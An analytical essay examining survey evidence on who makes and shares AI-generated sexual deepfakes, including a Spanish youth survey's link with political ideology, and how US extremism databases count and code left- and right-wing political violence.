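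A defender of the view could reply that tolerant friends are much less common than apps and photographs, and that having such friends determines who harasses people. That may be true, but people choose their friends. A man who enjoys humiliating women may look for friends who approve, or go to a forum where strangers will help him. Interviews with offenders can't show whether the friends changed him. To find that out, researchers would need to follow the same people over time.

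Access and motivation are easier to reconcile if people act when their motivation exceeds the effort required. Suppose motivation follows a bell curve in two groups of 100,000 people, and the second group's average is half a standard deviation higher. If a tool is difficult to use, only people whose motivation is at least three standard deviations above the first group's average use it. If the tool is easy to use, two standard deviations are enough.

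| | Offenders in the first group | Offenders in the second group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult tool | 135 | 621 | 4.6 |
| Easy tool | 2,275 | 6,681 | 2.9 |

The easier tool multiplies the number of offenders in both groups, even though nobody's character has changed. The more motivated group still offends more, and the gap in numbers grows, but the ratio between the groups falls. If real motivation works roughly like this, easier tools will make group membership a weaker guide to who offends, whether the groups differ in personality, sex or politics. The numbers depend on the bell curve of motivation, which nobody has measured for this kind of abuse.

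Access can also create a political difference among offenders. In the Canadian election data that Livernoche and colleagues analysed, right-leaning posts were far more concentrated on X than left-leaning ones, and Grok's image editor was built into X. If people on the left and right were equally inclined to misuse the editor, but more of those with access to it were on the right, most offenders would be on the right too. A researcher who found such a majority would have to compare it with the politics of everyone who used Grok to make images before concluding that ideology played a part.

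## What surveys of both ideology and AI abuse show

Only one published survey appears to have asked the same people about both their politics and what they have done with AI, which lets researchers compare offenders with everyone else. In their overview of research on sexual deepfakes, Döring and Le report that men and younger people consistently admit to more of this abuse, but they mention no findings about ideology. For *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes*, Desroches, Hull and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,700 people in England and Wales. Those who found sexual deepfakes acceptable were more likely to hold misogynistic views, watch pornography, feel positively about AI and be men under 45. The researchers published nothing about their politics, and finding a deepfake acceptable isn't the same as making one.

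### A survey of young people in Spain

The exception is a survey of 1,210 people aged 16 to 29 in Spain, analysed in *AI altered explicit imagery abuse* (G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido, 2026). A panel company ran the survey online in June and July 2024, with quotas for sex, age and region. Respondents placed themselves on a left–right scale, with 10 as the furthest right.

One question asked about "creating fake intimate or sexual content of close people", such as relatives, friends or classmates, with AI or something similar. People could answer that they had done it, had seen someone around them do it, or neither. Another question asked about sharing such content. Overall, 11.8% said they had made it and 12.6% said they had shared it. Both figures are high compared with the 3.2% of adults in three other countries who told Umbach and colleagues that they had made, shared or threatened to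 share sexual deepfakes.

The wording may explain some of the gap. "Or similar" could include ordinary photo editing, and the question about making fakes didn't mention consent, so a couple who faked a picture of themselves for fun might have answered yes. But someone who had only "undressed" celebrities or strangers could truthfully answer no.

According to the article's abstract, people on the right had a higher probability of "perpetration". The detailed results support that claim for sharing content but not for making it.

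| Position on the scale | People | Had made fakes | Had shared fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (0–3) | 247 | 11% | 10% |
| Centre (4–6) | 529 | 10% | 10% |
| Right (7–10) | 328 | 13% | 16% |

The differences in making could be due to chance. If ideology were unrelated to making, about one sample in five would still show differences at least this large (p = 0.195). When G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido put ideology into a statistical model with sex, age, education and other factors, its p-value was 0.946, so they dropped ideology from the model.

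For sharing, however, people on the right had 1.79 times the odds of people on the left in the final model (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 3.09). The true difference could therefore range from almost nothing to a tripling of the odds. People in the centre hardly differed from those on the left.

This result depends on roughly 20 people. About 52 of the 328 respondents on the right said they had shared a fake. If the rate had matched that of the other groups, the number would have been about 33. G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido also hadn't predicted this result, since their hypotheses concerned age, sex, sexual orientation and social class. They tried nine predictors in each of two models and dropped those that weren't statistically significant. With 18 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one would be significant by chance even if none of the predictors mattered.

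The link with sharing could still be real, which would matter because sharing a fake can humiliate the victim in front of friends or colleagues. G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido suggest that conservatives may resent feminist claims about bodily autonomy, or may share fakes as a kind of puritan punishment, but they tested neither idea. They do report that people who shared fakes gave more hostile and financial motives than people who made them, which might explain why politics would matter only for sharing. Part of that evidence, though, comes from asking why people in general make such content, so the answers may not describe the respondents' own motives.

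### How little the models explain

G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido used a statistic called Nagelkerke's R² to measure how well their models predicted abuse. It runs from 0, when a model does no better than giving everyone the same probability, to 1, when it predicts perfectly. The model for making fakes, which no longer included ideology, scored 0.063. The model for sharing them, which combined ideology, sex, education and sexual orientation, scored 0.10.

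Ideology alone accounts for even less of the variation in sharing, about 0.7%. This figure is the square of Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 and which the researchers calculated separately for each factor. For ideology and sharing, it was 0.084. The same calculation gives 1.3% for sexual orientation and 1.8% for education.

The model for making fakes also fits badly. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test groups people by their predicted chance of offending, then compares the predicted and actual numbers of offenders in each group. The mismatch for this model was too large to be plausibly due to chance (p = 0.001). One possible reason is that some factors have different effects on different people. If education mattered more for men than for women, for example, a single odds ratio would describe neither sex accurately. The article reports no such test for the sharing model.

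An odds ratio can be correct even when R² is low, because a factor can have a real effect on the average while explaining almost none of the differences between people. The most generous reading of the result for ideology seems to be that it has this kind of effect.

### What would happen if a company flagged the right

Suppose that a company knew the politics of these respondents and flagged everyone on the right as a likely sharer of sexual deepfakes. The table of rates is enough to work out how often it would be wrong:

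sharers on the right = 0.16 × 328 ≈ 52

sharers in the centre and on the left = 0.10 × 529 + 0.10 × 247 ≈ 78

positive predictive value = 52 / 328 ≈ 16%

share of sharers missed = 78 / (52 + 78) = 60%

The company would be wrong about 84% of the people it flagged and would miss 60% of the sharers. If it instead picked 328 people at random, it would be wrong about 88% of them, so knowing people's politics would help only slightly.

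It could do as well or better with other facts about the respondents:

| Group flagged | People flagged | Wrongly flagged | Sharers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the right | 328 | 84% | 60% |
| People who aren't heterosexual | 235 | 80% | 70% |
| People with no more than compulsory education | 545 | 83% | 38% |
| Men | 623 | 85% | 39% |

Education predicts sharing better than ideology does on both measures, though it identifies more sharers partly because the company would flag many more people. Even so, hardly anyone proposes targeting safeguards at people who left school early.

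Even these figures overstate how well the rule would work, because the base rate in this survey was so high. If only 3.2% of people shared such fakes and those on the right were still 1.6 times as likely as others to do it, about 4% of the people the company flagged would be sharers. The company would be wrong about the other 96% and would still miss 60% of offenders.

### Careless answers

When few people have done something, survey respondents who answer without reading the question can outnumber them. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, explain how this distorts surveys about support for political violence. Earlier researchers asked Americans how far violence by their own party was justified, and counted four of the five answers as support. Someone who ticks a box at random will seem to support violence 80%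 of the time. If nobody supported violence but 31% of a sample answered at random, the survey would report about 25% support (0.31 × 0.8).

Westwood and colleagues checked whether respondents were paying attention by having them read a short news story about an attack and then asking which state it happened in. In one experiment, the story was about an invented political murder. Of the respondents who named the wrong state, 34% said the killing was justified, compared with 4% of those who named the right one.

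Careless survey answers can create or enlarge differences between groups, as well as blur them. Westwood and colleagues give an example in which careless respondents tend both to claim a certain trait and to endorse violence. A true difference of 10 percentage points in support for violence between people with and without the trait then appears as nearly 22 points.

They found something similar in real data on aggressive personality. With the old question and the whole sample, the most aggressive people were 82 percentage points more likely than the least aggressive to support violence. The gap fell to 67 points when they excluded careless respondents, and to 20 points when they also asked about a specific act. They conclude that the original estimate of the relationship was about four times too high. By their figures, though, asking about a specific act narrowed the gap much more than excluding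 careless respondents did.

Kalmoe and Mason, who devised the old question, replied that both teams' tests linked violent views to partisan contexts, so politics mattered beyond general aggressiveness. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* describes the link between attitudes and violent behaviour as well established, even if measurement problems can change its apparent size. But respondents often misunderstand the questions. Ohio State University's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence* describes a study in which an AI interviewer asked people to explain their answers. Most of those who had endorsed political violence had misread the question, and some had taken "force" to mean legal pressure.

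The Spanish questionnaire had 95 questions and items, and the article doesn't mention any attention checks. Someone who clicked at random on the question about sharing fakes would confess one time in three. If the true rate were 3.2% and 31% of the sample clicked at random, the survey would find a rate of 12.5%, almost exactly what it did find. That doesn't show that this happened. Young people probably share more deepfakes than adults in general, and 31% would be a very bad sample. (That many people did name the wrong state in one of the American experiments, but not all of them can have been answering at random.)

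Random clicking wouldn't explain the difference between left and right, however, because a random click is as likely to land at one end of the scale as at the other. Carelessly picking the highest number every time could explain it. Someone who did that would appear both very right-wing and very religious, and the most religious respondents did report more sharing (15%, against 9% and 11% in the other groups). But it is at least as likely that this pattern arises because people on the right are more religious.

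Groups can also differ in how honestly they answer. *Health Disparities Across Education*, which compared Americans' reports of their health with objective measurements, found that college graduates who were obese or had high cholesterol were more likely to deny it. If educated Spaniards were similarly reluctant to admit to deepfakes, education would look more protective than it is. Politics could also affect honesty, because someone on the left who regards sexual deepfakes as violence against women may find it harder to confess. If 16% of people on each side had shared a fake, and three in eight of the sharers on the left denied it but none on the right did, the survey would show 16% on the right and 10% on the left.

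### People who answer as a joke

Some people lie in surveys for fun. *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders* (Robinson-Cimpian, 2014) studied teenagers who give extreme and possibly untruthful answers to several questions. They are a particular problem for research on minorities, because if even a small share of a large majority falsely claim to belong to a small minority, they can make up much of that minority in the data. According to the University of Illinois, 80% of the teenagers with the most extreme patterns of answers said they were lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning, and 75% said they had a physical disability. Among those with more moderate answers, the figures were 1% and 2%.

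This matters for the Spanish survey because sexual orientation had a larger odds ratio for sharing than ideology did. The odds of sharing were 3.28 times as high for non-heterosexual respondents as for heterosexual ones, with an interval of 2.16 to 4.99. But 20% of non-heterosexual respondents said they had shared a fake, compared with 11% of heterosexual respondents, which implies an odds ratio of only about 2. The model's ratio is presumably higher partly because non-heterosexual respondents were more often women or on the left, groups that shared less. G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido don't discuss the difference.

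If 24 of the 235 people in this group, or 2% of the full sample, were heterosexual people answering as a joke who confessed to everything, they would account for the whole difference between 11% and 20%. Westwood and colleagues used a question about shark bites to estimate that 2.7% of their own respondents were trolling. Removing such people made little difference to average support for violence, but an equally small group could greatly change a comparison like the Spanish one.

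Studies of schoolchildren suggest that such jokes cluster around this subject. For *Adolescents with same-sex interest*, Finnish researchers excluded pupils who claimed both to suffer from at least six of eight faults in their school building and to brush their teeth less than once a week. The excluded pupils were significantly more likely to report same-sex interest. In *Gender identity and sexual orientation in Austrian adolescents*, respondents gave more mocking answers about orientation than about gender, and the most common joke was "combat helicopter". Adults may be more serious. In *Mapping diversity in gender identity and gender roles across sex and age*, a large Dutch study, only a small minority gave joking or annoyed answers about gender. The Spanish respondents, aged 16 to 29, fall between these groups.

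Robinson-Cimpian proposed removing people with implausible patterns of answers and checking whether a difference between groups remains. The Spanish data are public, so anyone could run this test on the results for both sexual orientation and ideology.

### Why one correlation and not the other?

This survey does not justify a threat model that tells reviewers to watch gay and bisexual users. The result for sexual orientation may be partly due to joke answers, its cause is unknown, and reviewers who followed it would be wrong about 80% of the people they flagged. The same objections apply to ideology, for which the statistical evidence is weaker. The interval for ideology almost reaches 1, and ideology predicted only sharing, while sexual orientation predicted making as well.

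One good reason to trust the result on ideology more than the one on sexual orientation is that it fits earlier evidence. Research on hostile sexism had already given some grounds to expect more of this abuse from the right. The result on sexual orientation was a surprise, because G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido had expected heterosexual people to offend more.

That argument only slightly strengthens the case for ideology as a predictor. Hostile sexism should also lead people to make deepfakes, but the survey found no clear difference between left and right in making them. The surprising correlation with sexual orientation also has some outside support. RMIT University's *One in seven adults have experienced someone threaten to share their intimate images* describes a survey of more than 16,000 adults in which LGBTQ+ people were more likely to report both suffering and committing sexual extortion.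 Joke responses could have affected that survey in the same way. Anyone who includes the correlation with politics in a threat model but leaves out the stronger one with sexual orientation is therefore relying mostly on prior assumptions about politics.

The law doesn't easily separate political opinions from sexual orientation either. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation puts both in the same category of sensitive data, which companies may process only under special conditions.

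### More men than women say they are victims

A survey can differ widely from other evidence, even on a question as basic as the sex of the victims. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (November 2026) reports on an RMIT survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. In the survey, 7% said that someone had made or shared an AI-generated intimate image of them without consent, or had threatened to release one. The rate was 10.2% among men and 3.8% among women, whereas about four in five of the people in Grok's sexualised images looked female.

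Both findings could be accurate. The survey counted people rather than images, and it included threats, so a man counts as a victim if a blackmailer threatened him with a fake, even if no picture ever appeared online. The survey may also have missed more women than men. Nicola Henry, who led the study, told The Queenslander that some people may never find out that such images of them exist. Women would be less likely to find out if offenders more often keep fakes of women to themselves or share them privately.

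False answers might also explain why more men than women said they were victims. If men's true rate were the same as women's, a little over 6% of men would have had to answer wrongly. That is more than double the share of trolls that Westwood and colleagues found, so jokes alone probably can't explain the difference, though jokes and carelessness together might explain part of it. Women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety. This could mean that men suffered milder abuse, or that some of the abuse they reported never happened.

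A company that relied on the headline rates would design its protections mainly for men. Most people would want more evidence before doing that, and they should be as careful with findings that match what they already believe. The Queenslander reports that the study, which Google helped to fund, used the same international dataset as earlier work, apparently including the research in which men admitted to more offending than women did. If so, a man who answered yes to every question would have raised both the headline rate for men and men's rate of admitted offending.

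Some evidence on offenders' sex comes from sources other than surveys. Döring and Le report that in social media posts about sexual deepfakes, the identifiable perpetrators are mostly men and the victims mostly women. No comparable check exists yet for the link between right-wing politics and sharing sexual deepfakes.

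## How extremism databases count and code incidents

Surveys provide little evidence about the politics of people who use AI to harass others, so anyone who wants to rank political groups by danger usually turns to databases of extremist violence. Some of these cover several decades and thousands of cases, but their totals often conflict. When the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported that left-wing attacks had overtaken right-wing ones in 2025, other extremism researchers accused it of leaving out right-wing attacks, and conservative commentators accused it of leaving out left-wing ones.

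### How an event becomes a row

In February 2025 a Wisconsin teenager murdered his parents as part of a plot that included a drone attack on President Trump. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026) coded the case as white supremacist, but CSIS did not count it as right-wing terrorism. T2V, a University of Maryland database of terrorism and other planned violence, has no variable for ideology. PIRUS, the database of individual extremists that Jasko and colleagues used, ends in 2022, before the case.

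Researchers can only code events they hear about. START, the terrorism research centre that runs T2V and PIRUS, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that T2V's staff use news reports and court records but not social media posts. ISD's analysts also monitor extremists online. For PIRUS, START collected about 4,000 names, checked which people qualified and coded a random sample of those who did. Since 2019 it has tried to include everyone who qualifies.

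A coder then applies an inclusion rule. CSIS requires premeditated violence, or the threat of it, meant to achieve a political goal by affecting a wide audience. START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook* (2026) sets a broader rule that also admits school and workplace attacks with no political motive. A foiled plot qualifies for T2V if the plotter had picked a target and taken at least one step, such as buying a weapon. PIRUS can include people who planned no violence. Someone with extremist beliefs can qualify through active association with a group whose leader has been indicted for a violent political crime, and subscribing to the group's newsletter counts as active association.

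Coders next assign an ideology label. CSIS's right-wing category includes racism, misogyny and opposition to abortion, and its left-wing category includes anti-capitalism, black nationalism and animal rights. CSIS codes hostility to the government as right-wing if the attacker thinks the government is tyrannical and as left-wing if he thinks it is a tool of oppression, but these views can be hard to tell apart. Allison (2021), in *The Devil's in the Details—or Is He?*, describes Eric Frein, who killed a Pennsylvania state trooper in 2014 and wrote to his parents that only another revolution could bring back lost liberties. New America, another think tank, coded Frein as right-wing, while CSIS coded him as left-wing. Allison thinks the letter supports neither label.

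Most projects have someone check the coding. According to the Prosecution Project, a database of political felony cases, two coders research each case and a third verifies it. T2V's data manager or principal investigator reviews every entry. A second coder catches mistakes and unusual judgements, but if the coding rules favour one side, two careful coders will both reproduce that bias.

The databases also count different things. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts people murdered in politically motivated attacks, so a failed bombing adds nothing to its total.

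| Database | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Terrorist attacks and plots | 1994 onwards |
| PIRUS | People who became extremists | 1948–2022 |
| T2V | Attacks and plots, political or not | 2023 onwards |
| Prosecution Project | Defendants in felony cases | 1990 onwards |
| ISD | Attacks and plots linked to extremism, online radicalisation or a grievance | Yearly reviews of 2024 and 2025 |
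| Cato | People killed | 1975 onwards |

Databases that agree on the facts can still rank ideologies differently if one counts incidents and another counts people. On 4 July 2025 a group attacked an immigration detention centre in Alvarado, Texas. CSIS counts that as one left-wing incident, but police arrested 14 suspects, so a database of defendants could have 14 entries for it. The riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 can raise the right-wing count in the same way. Prosecutors charged about 1,000 people, but START added only those with known links to extremist groups or movements to PIRUS, because the rest would have swamped the data. If it had added 1,000 right-wing rioters to the sample that Jasko and colleagues used, the right's share would have risen from 59% to 75%.

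### One year, several totals

For 1 January to 4 July 2025, CSIS counted five left-wing incidents and one right-wing incident, the killing of the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband. T2V lists 154 terrorist attacks and plots across all ideologies for the first six months. The total rises to more than 520 with school attacks and other targeted violence, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Political violence in the US is rising* (2026).

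Figures for the whole year differ just as much. WaterISAC's *Center for Strategic and International Studies* (2026), a summary of CSIS's latest threat assessment, gives 40 attacks and 31 deaths. Zoschak and Keneally counted 74 attacks and plots and 50 deaths. HSToday's *Report Tracks Nearly 3,000 Terrorism and Targeted Violence Incidents Across U.S* reports 332 terrorism incidents in T2V for 2025, up from 256 in 2023.

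| Database | Part of 2025 | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | To 4 July | Left-wing incidents | 5 |
| CSIS | To 4 July | Right-wing incidents | 1 |
| T2V | January to June | Terrorism of every ideology | 154 |
| CSIS | Whole year | All attacks | 40 |
| CSIS | Whole year | Antigovernment incidents | 20 (10 left, 8 right) |
| ISD | Whole year | All attacks and plots | 74 (7 tied to left-wing causes) |
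| T2V | Whole year | Terrorism of every ideology | 332 |

T2V's totals are larger partly because it includes arson and other serious property damage. It also counts a foiled plot once for each target, so a foiled plan to bomb three buildings would count as three incidents.

ISD counted seven left-wing incidents but gave no right-wing total. Its analysts code specific motives, such as white supremacy, and avoid the labels "left" and "right" as too broad. They made an exception for the left because journalists and scholars were paying so much attention to left-wing violence. A similar count for the right could start with three white supremacist incidents and the Hortman killing, which ISD coded as a blend of anti-abortion and anti-LGBTQ+ motives. Two school shooters who had engaged with neo-Nazi ideas are harder to classify, as is a man who fired at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention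 over COVID-19 vaccines. The right-wing total would be between four and seven, depending on how many of these three cases are included.

Both figures are far below the 32 incidents for which ISD could not identify a motive. Some attackers left too little evidence, and others had beliefs that made no sense together. ISD also left out an estimated 100 to 500 school threats because it knew too little about them. If even a tenth of the unknown cases had political motives from the same side, the ranking could change.

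### Recounting the first half of 2025

Michael Jensen, who used to work on T2V, and Cooter criticized the CSIS report in *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (Just Security, 2025). They argued that five incidents were too few to justify calling the year the left's most violent in three decades, and that CSIS had not explained why it left out similar right-wing cases.

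Jensen and Cooter's main example is the plot against Trump. CSIS left out the teenager behind it, who had already killed two people, but counted a woman who approached police in Washington with two Molotov cocktails and said she wanted to kill members of the administration. Jensen and Cooter name four more cases that might qualify as right-wing: a man accused of stalking the mayor of Salt Lake City over her pride flag policies, and plots against an Islamic centre in Arizona, a shopping mall in Washington state and synagogues in Massachusetts. They also mention half a dozen school attacks and plots with some neo-Nazi or far-right inspiration.

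CSIS also left out incidents on the other side. Its appendix describes more than 20 attacks on Tesla vehicles and facilities by opponents of Elon Musk, which CSIS considered economic vandalism. It classified three attacks over the war in Gaza as ethnonationalist: an arson at the home of Pennsylvania's governor, the murder of two Israeli Embassy staff, and a firebombing in Boulder, Colorado. The table adds the disputed cases one group at a time.

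| Counting rule | Left | Right | Side with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS's published count | 5 | 1 | Left |
| Add the plot against Trump | 5 | 2 | Left |
| Also add the four other right-wing cases | 5 | 6 | Right |
| Also call the pro-Palestinian attacks left-wing | 8 | 6 | Left |
| Also add the school cases | 8 | 12 | Right |
| Also add the Tesla attacks | More than 28 | 12 | Left |

The side with the higher count changes four times across these rules, and a reasonable person could defend any of them. A partisan who knew the cases in advance could pick whichever rule gave the desired answer. Adding more of T2V's incidents wouldn't settle which side has more. Jensen and Cooter count 13 attacks and plots against people protesting peacefully, which would raise the right's total to about 25, and at least 20 against immigration officers or facilities, which would raise the left's past 40. They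 caution that nobody has yet examined all of those attackers' motives.

The table also gives every incident the same weight, so a burnt car counts as much as an assassination. The five left-wing incidents CSIS counted killed nobody, while the one right-wing incident killed two people. If the plot against Trump and the pro-Palestinian attacks were included, right-wing incidents would account for four deaths and left-wing incidents for at least two. Death counts are no better a basis for ranking anyone than incident counts.

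Chance alone could produce a split like CSIS's. If each of six incidents were equally likely to come from either side, the split would be five to one or more uneven about 22% of the time. The fall in right-wing attacks is harder to explain by chance. CSIS had been recording about 20 a year, or about ten every six months. If attacks occurred independently at that rate, only about one six-month period in 2,000 would have one attack or none.

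That result also depends on the missing cases. Including the plot against Trump and the other four gives the right six incidents, and six or fewer would happen by chance about 13% of the time. But this comparison is unfair to CSIS because nobody appears to have applied the looser rule to earlier years, which would probably raise the average above 20.

The later figures suggest that left-wing incidents did rise under CSIS's rules. CSIS counted ten left-wing antigovernment incidents in 2025, compared with an average of four left-wing incidents of any kind a year from 2016 to 2024. However, it may have changed some rules in between. CSIS warns in its *U.S. Terrorism Incidents Dataset* (2026) that the current data may not reproduce its older figures. No comparable count by ideology is available yet for 2026, though WaterISAC mentions at least four extremist attacks in the United States after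 American military action in Iran began on 28 February.

### Longer periods

Ten-year totals are more stable. In the decade to July 2025, CSIS attributes 112 deaths to right-wing attacks, 82 to jihadist ones and 13 to left-wing ones. Ten of the 13 people killed by left-wing attackers were police officers.

Only a very different definition would reverse that order. In *Debunked! Most Political Violence Does Not, In Fact, Come From The Right*, Ungar-Sargon cites a list of 19 people who died in the first two weeks of the 2020 riots over the police killing of George Floyd, and says that databases should count them. If CSIS attributed all 19 deaths to the left, whoever killed them, and added the two embassy staff and Charlie Kirk, the left's total would be 35, still less than a third of the right's.

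The percentages quoted from such data are less reliable than the ranking of the categories. The right caused 54% of the deaths in CSIS's three categories, but 90% if jihadists are excluded. PBS's *Right-wing extremist violence is more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence* puts the right's share of domestic terrorism deaths since 2001 at about 75% to 80%. Each figure may be correct for its own period and definition, so a writer can choose one that alarms or reassures readers.

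Counts of incidents depend even more on the rules. In 2020 the CSIS dataset had 893 incidents from January 1994 to May 2020, including 511 right-wing and 222 left-wing incidents. By 2025 it had only 750, although it covered five more years. The averages in the 2025 report imply a total of about 500 right-wing incidents. They also imply about 17 left-wing incidents from 1994 to 2010, and the report counts 41 since 2016. It gives no figure for 2011 to 2015, but if those years resembled the ones around them, the left-wing total is between 60 and 80, down from 222 in the 2020 data.

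The ratio of right-wing to left-wing incidents rose from just over two to one to somewhere between six and eight to one, mostly because left-wing incidents disappeared from the data. The most likely reason is that CSIS now excludes property attacks like those of the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front, which hit laboratories, logging operations and building sites hundreds of times without hurting anyone. The conservative complaint that these rules reduce the count of left-wing incidents has some merit, but the right was well ahead under the old rules too.

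### How many errors are there?

Allison rechecked the 2020 version of the CSIS data against court documents and news reports, and found dozens of mistakes in both directions. CSIS had coded an attack on the Family Research Council as right-wing, although the gunman was angry at the group's opposition to gay rights. It had coded the bombing of a Walmart as left-wing, although the bomber was angry that the shop had stopped selling a flag with a Confederate emblem. It had also coded an explosion in a Target toilet as right-wing, although a woman had caused it by mixing chemicals to get high.

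By Allison's count, CSIS wrongly coded 32 incidents as right-wing, 15 as left-wing and three as religious. (These add up to 50, though the article gives the total as 43.) The error rates were similar, at 6.3% of right-wing incidents and 6.8% of left-wing ones. Allison also found 19 incidents that CSIS should have included, 17 right-wing and two jihadist. A team trying to make the right look worse would probably not have left out 17 right-wing incidents.

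Attacks by unknown people create a larger uncertainty. If someone burned a synagogue or a mosque and was never caught, CSIS generally assumed a right-wing motive. Allison thinks most of these guesses were correct, but there were scores of them, perhaps hundreds. The guesses also make some findings circular, since nobody can use such cases to show that right-wing extremists attack synagogues.

None of this would have changed the order. Several of the 32 incidents wrongly coded as right-wing were jihadist or had no clear ideology, but even if all 32 had been left-wing, the right would still lead by 479 to 254. If CSIS then removed another 200 right-wing incidents because the attacker was unknown, the right would still lead by 279 to 254.

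Allison found that New America's list of deadly attacks since 2001 omitted about 18 right-wing attacks and up to seven cases of left-wing, anti-white or Black separatist violence. The list held 43 right-wing attacks and four by left-wing or Black separatist attackers. Adding all the missing cases would lower the ratio from about eleven to one to between five and six to one. Allison still considered right-wing extremism the greatest domestic terrorist threat in 2021, and worried mainly that careless coding would give people a reason to dismiss the experts.

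### CSIS answers its critics

Byman and McCabe (2025) replied to the criticism of their CSIS report in December 2025. In *The Difficulty of Coding Terrorism*, they wrote that critics who worried about small numbers and inconsistent definitions "are not wrong", and described 11 difficulties that anyone who codes terrorism will face.

Five of these concern which incidents belong in a database. Coders must decide whether to include attacks by mentally ill people, plots that cross borders, damage to property alone, attacks on politicians with no clear political motive, and violence that may not have been aimed at a wider audience. For example, the man who shot at Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in 2024 had reportedly looked up events for both Trump and Joe Biden, so calling the shooting political violence because of the victim would be a guess about the motive.

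Some incidents are hard to label by ideology. Some attackers mix ideologies, as the gunmen in El Paso and Buffalo did when they blamed immigrants and racial minorities for damaging the environment. CSIS coded both attacks as right-wing. Single causes such as abortion don't always belong to a broader ideology, and violence over Israel and Palestine doesn't fit the usual categories well. Incident data are also hard to interpret because police look harder for some plots than for others, deaths are a poor measure of political impact, and a few borderline cases can reverse a trend when the totals are low.

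Byman and McCabe reply candidly, and CSIS has since published its data and codebook. But they explain why the decisions are hard without defending each one. They don't say why the woman with the Molotov cocktails counted and the teenager in Wisconsin didn't, though they accept that reasonable people could have left her out.

CSIS's treatment of property damage is also open to criticism. Byman told Michigan Public (2025) that CSIS concentrated on risk to life, so neither a swastika on a synagogue nor the Tesla arsons would count, which excludes incidents on both sides. However, CSIS makes an exception for serious damage where a history of violence makes an attack an implicit threat to kill. Most of these cases are arsons at religious buildings, abortion-related targets and political offices. They include six firebombings of anti-abortion centres in 2022, which CSIS counted partly because of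 the exception and classed as left-wing. Still, an arson at a church qualifies more easily than one at a car dealership, and this kept the left-wing total down in 2025.

### The charges from the right

Conservative writers have mostly criticized the Prosecution Project, which *The Economist* used after Kirk's murder to report that more incidents seemed to come from the right. The researcher Michael Loadenthal started the project with a class in 2017, when students wanted to compare the sentences of white nationalists and left-wing defendants but could find no data. It now has nearly 10,000 cases, according to the University of Cincinnati's *UC students study political violence in America* (2024).

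In September 2025 The Federalist's *The Study You're Citing About Right-Wing Violence Is Full Of Fake Data* accused the left of inflating the numbers. Ungar-Sargon, a television presenter writing for the conservative Daily Wire, searched the database and could not find Kirk's accused killer, the man accused of shooting the embassy staff, or either of the men who tried to kill Trump in 2024. It listed only five left-wing incidents for the summer of 2020. Yet it had ten entries for drug crimes by an Aryan Brotherhood methamphetamine gang, and others for people who had blocked abortion clinics or vandalised an LGBTQ crossing.

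The Prosecution Project's methods explain the missing names fairly well. It describes itself as a record of prosecutions, not of violent acts, so it leaves out attackers who die at the scene, such as the Butler gunman. A new case usually takes several months to appear, and coders often can't finish it until the defendant is sentenced, which may take years. This delay accounts for the absence of the two murder suspects from 2025. It is a weaker explanation for the absence of the other man who tried to kill Trump, since prosecutors had charged him in 2024.

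The delay doesn't resolve the complaint about drug crimes. A gang member who makes methamphetamine for money may hold racist beliefs, but the crime isn't political violence. Simply counting such entries makes the right look more violent. The Washington Examiner's *Liberals rely on skewed studies to claim right-wing violence is more common* found a similar problem in data from the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group. The data included killings by suspected white supremacists that arose from a custody dispute and a prison escape.

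Users can avoid much of this by filtering the cases. Allen, in *Political violence in the US*, used the Prosecution Project's data but kept only violent crimes with an ideological motive and a guilty verdict. This filter removes the drug gang, but it can't add people who were never prosecuted. If prosecutors dropped many riot cases in 2020, the data will permanently underrepresent the left's violence that summer.

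The Washington Examiner's *The shoddy efforts to pin political violence on the Right* argues that the project reflects Loadenthal's own left-wing politics. That is a reason to check the coding but not evidence of an error. The newspaper's objection to CSIS's ethnonationalist label is better supported. Its *Top study exaggerating threat of right-wing extremism draws data from the SPLC* points out that two of the people who carried out attacks over Gaza allegedly called themselves socialists, and that the man who set fire to the governor's home had shared anarchist material. Byman and McCabe accept that much recent hostility to Israel is closer to the left. But CSIS had used the same label since long before 2025, so it did not invent the category to protect anyone.

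Ungar-Sargon mentions the Cato Institute only in passing, saying that others have shown the limits of its research. Cato counts murders, which avoids arguments about vandalism and plots but lets a few mass killings determine the result. Ungar-Sargon's conclusion that "the bullets are only flying in one direction" is wrong by any of these databases. Hortman and her husband died in a shooting that CSIS and ISD both attribute to right-wing causes.

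### Pressure on the people who collect the data

Several databases depend on funding from a government that has strong views about what the data should show. The Department of Homeland Security funded T2V from February 2024 until it ended the project in March 2025, as HSToday's *T2V Terrorism and Targeted Violence Project Terminated* (2025) reported. START now pays for T2V with subscriptions and data licences. The database has still expanded since the cut to cover all of 2025, but outsiders who want to check its coding must now apply for access. PIRUS stopped at 2022 for lack of resources, and START says any extension will depend on new funding.

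Jipson and Becker report in *Trump Admin deleted study showing domestic terrorist are most often right-wing* that the Justice Department also removed from its website a study that said far-right violence "continues to outpace" other kinds. The removal makes the study's figures harder to examine but doesn't make them wrong.

In April 2026, prosecutors obtained an indictment against the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights group that publishes a map of American hate groups. The SPLC pleaded not guilty. An indictment is only an accusation, but Ungar-Sargon treats this one as proof that the SPLC manufactured the racist violence it was recording.

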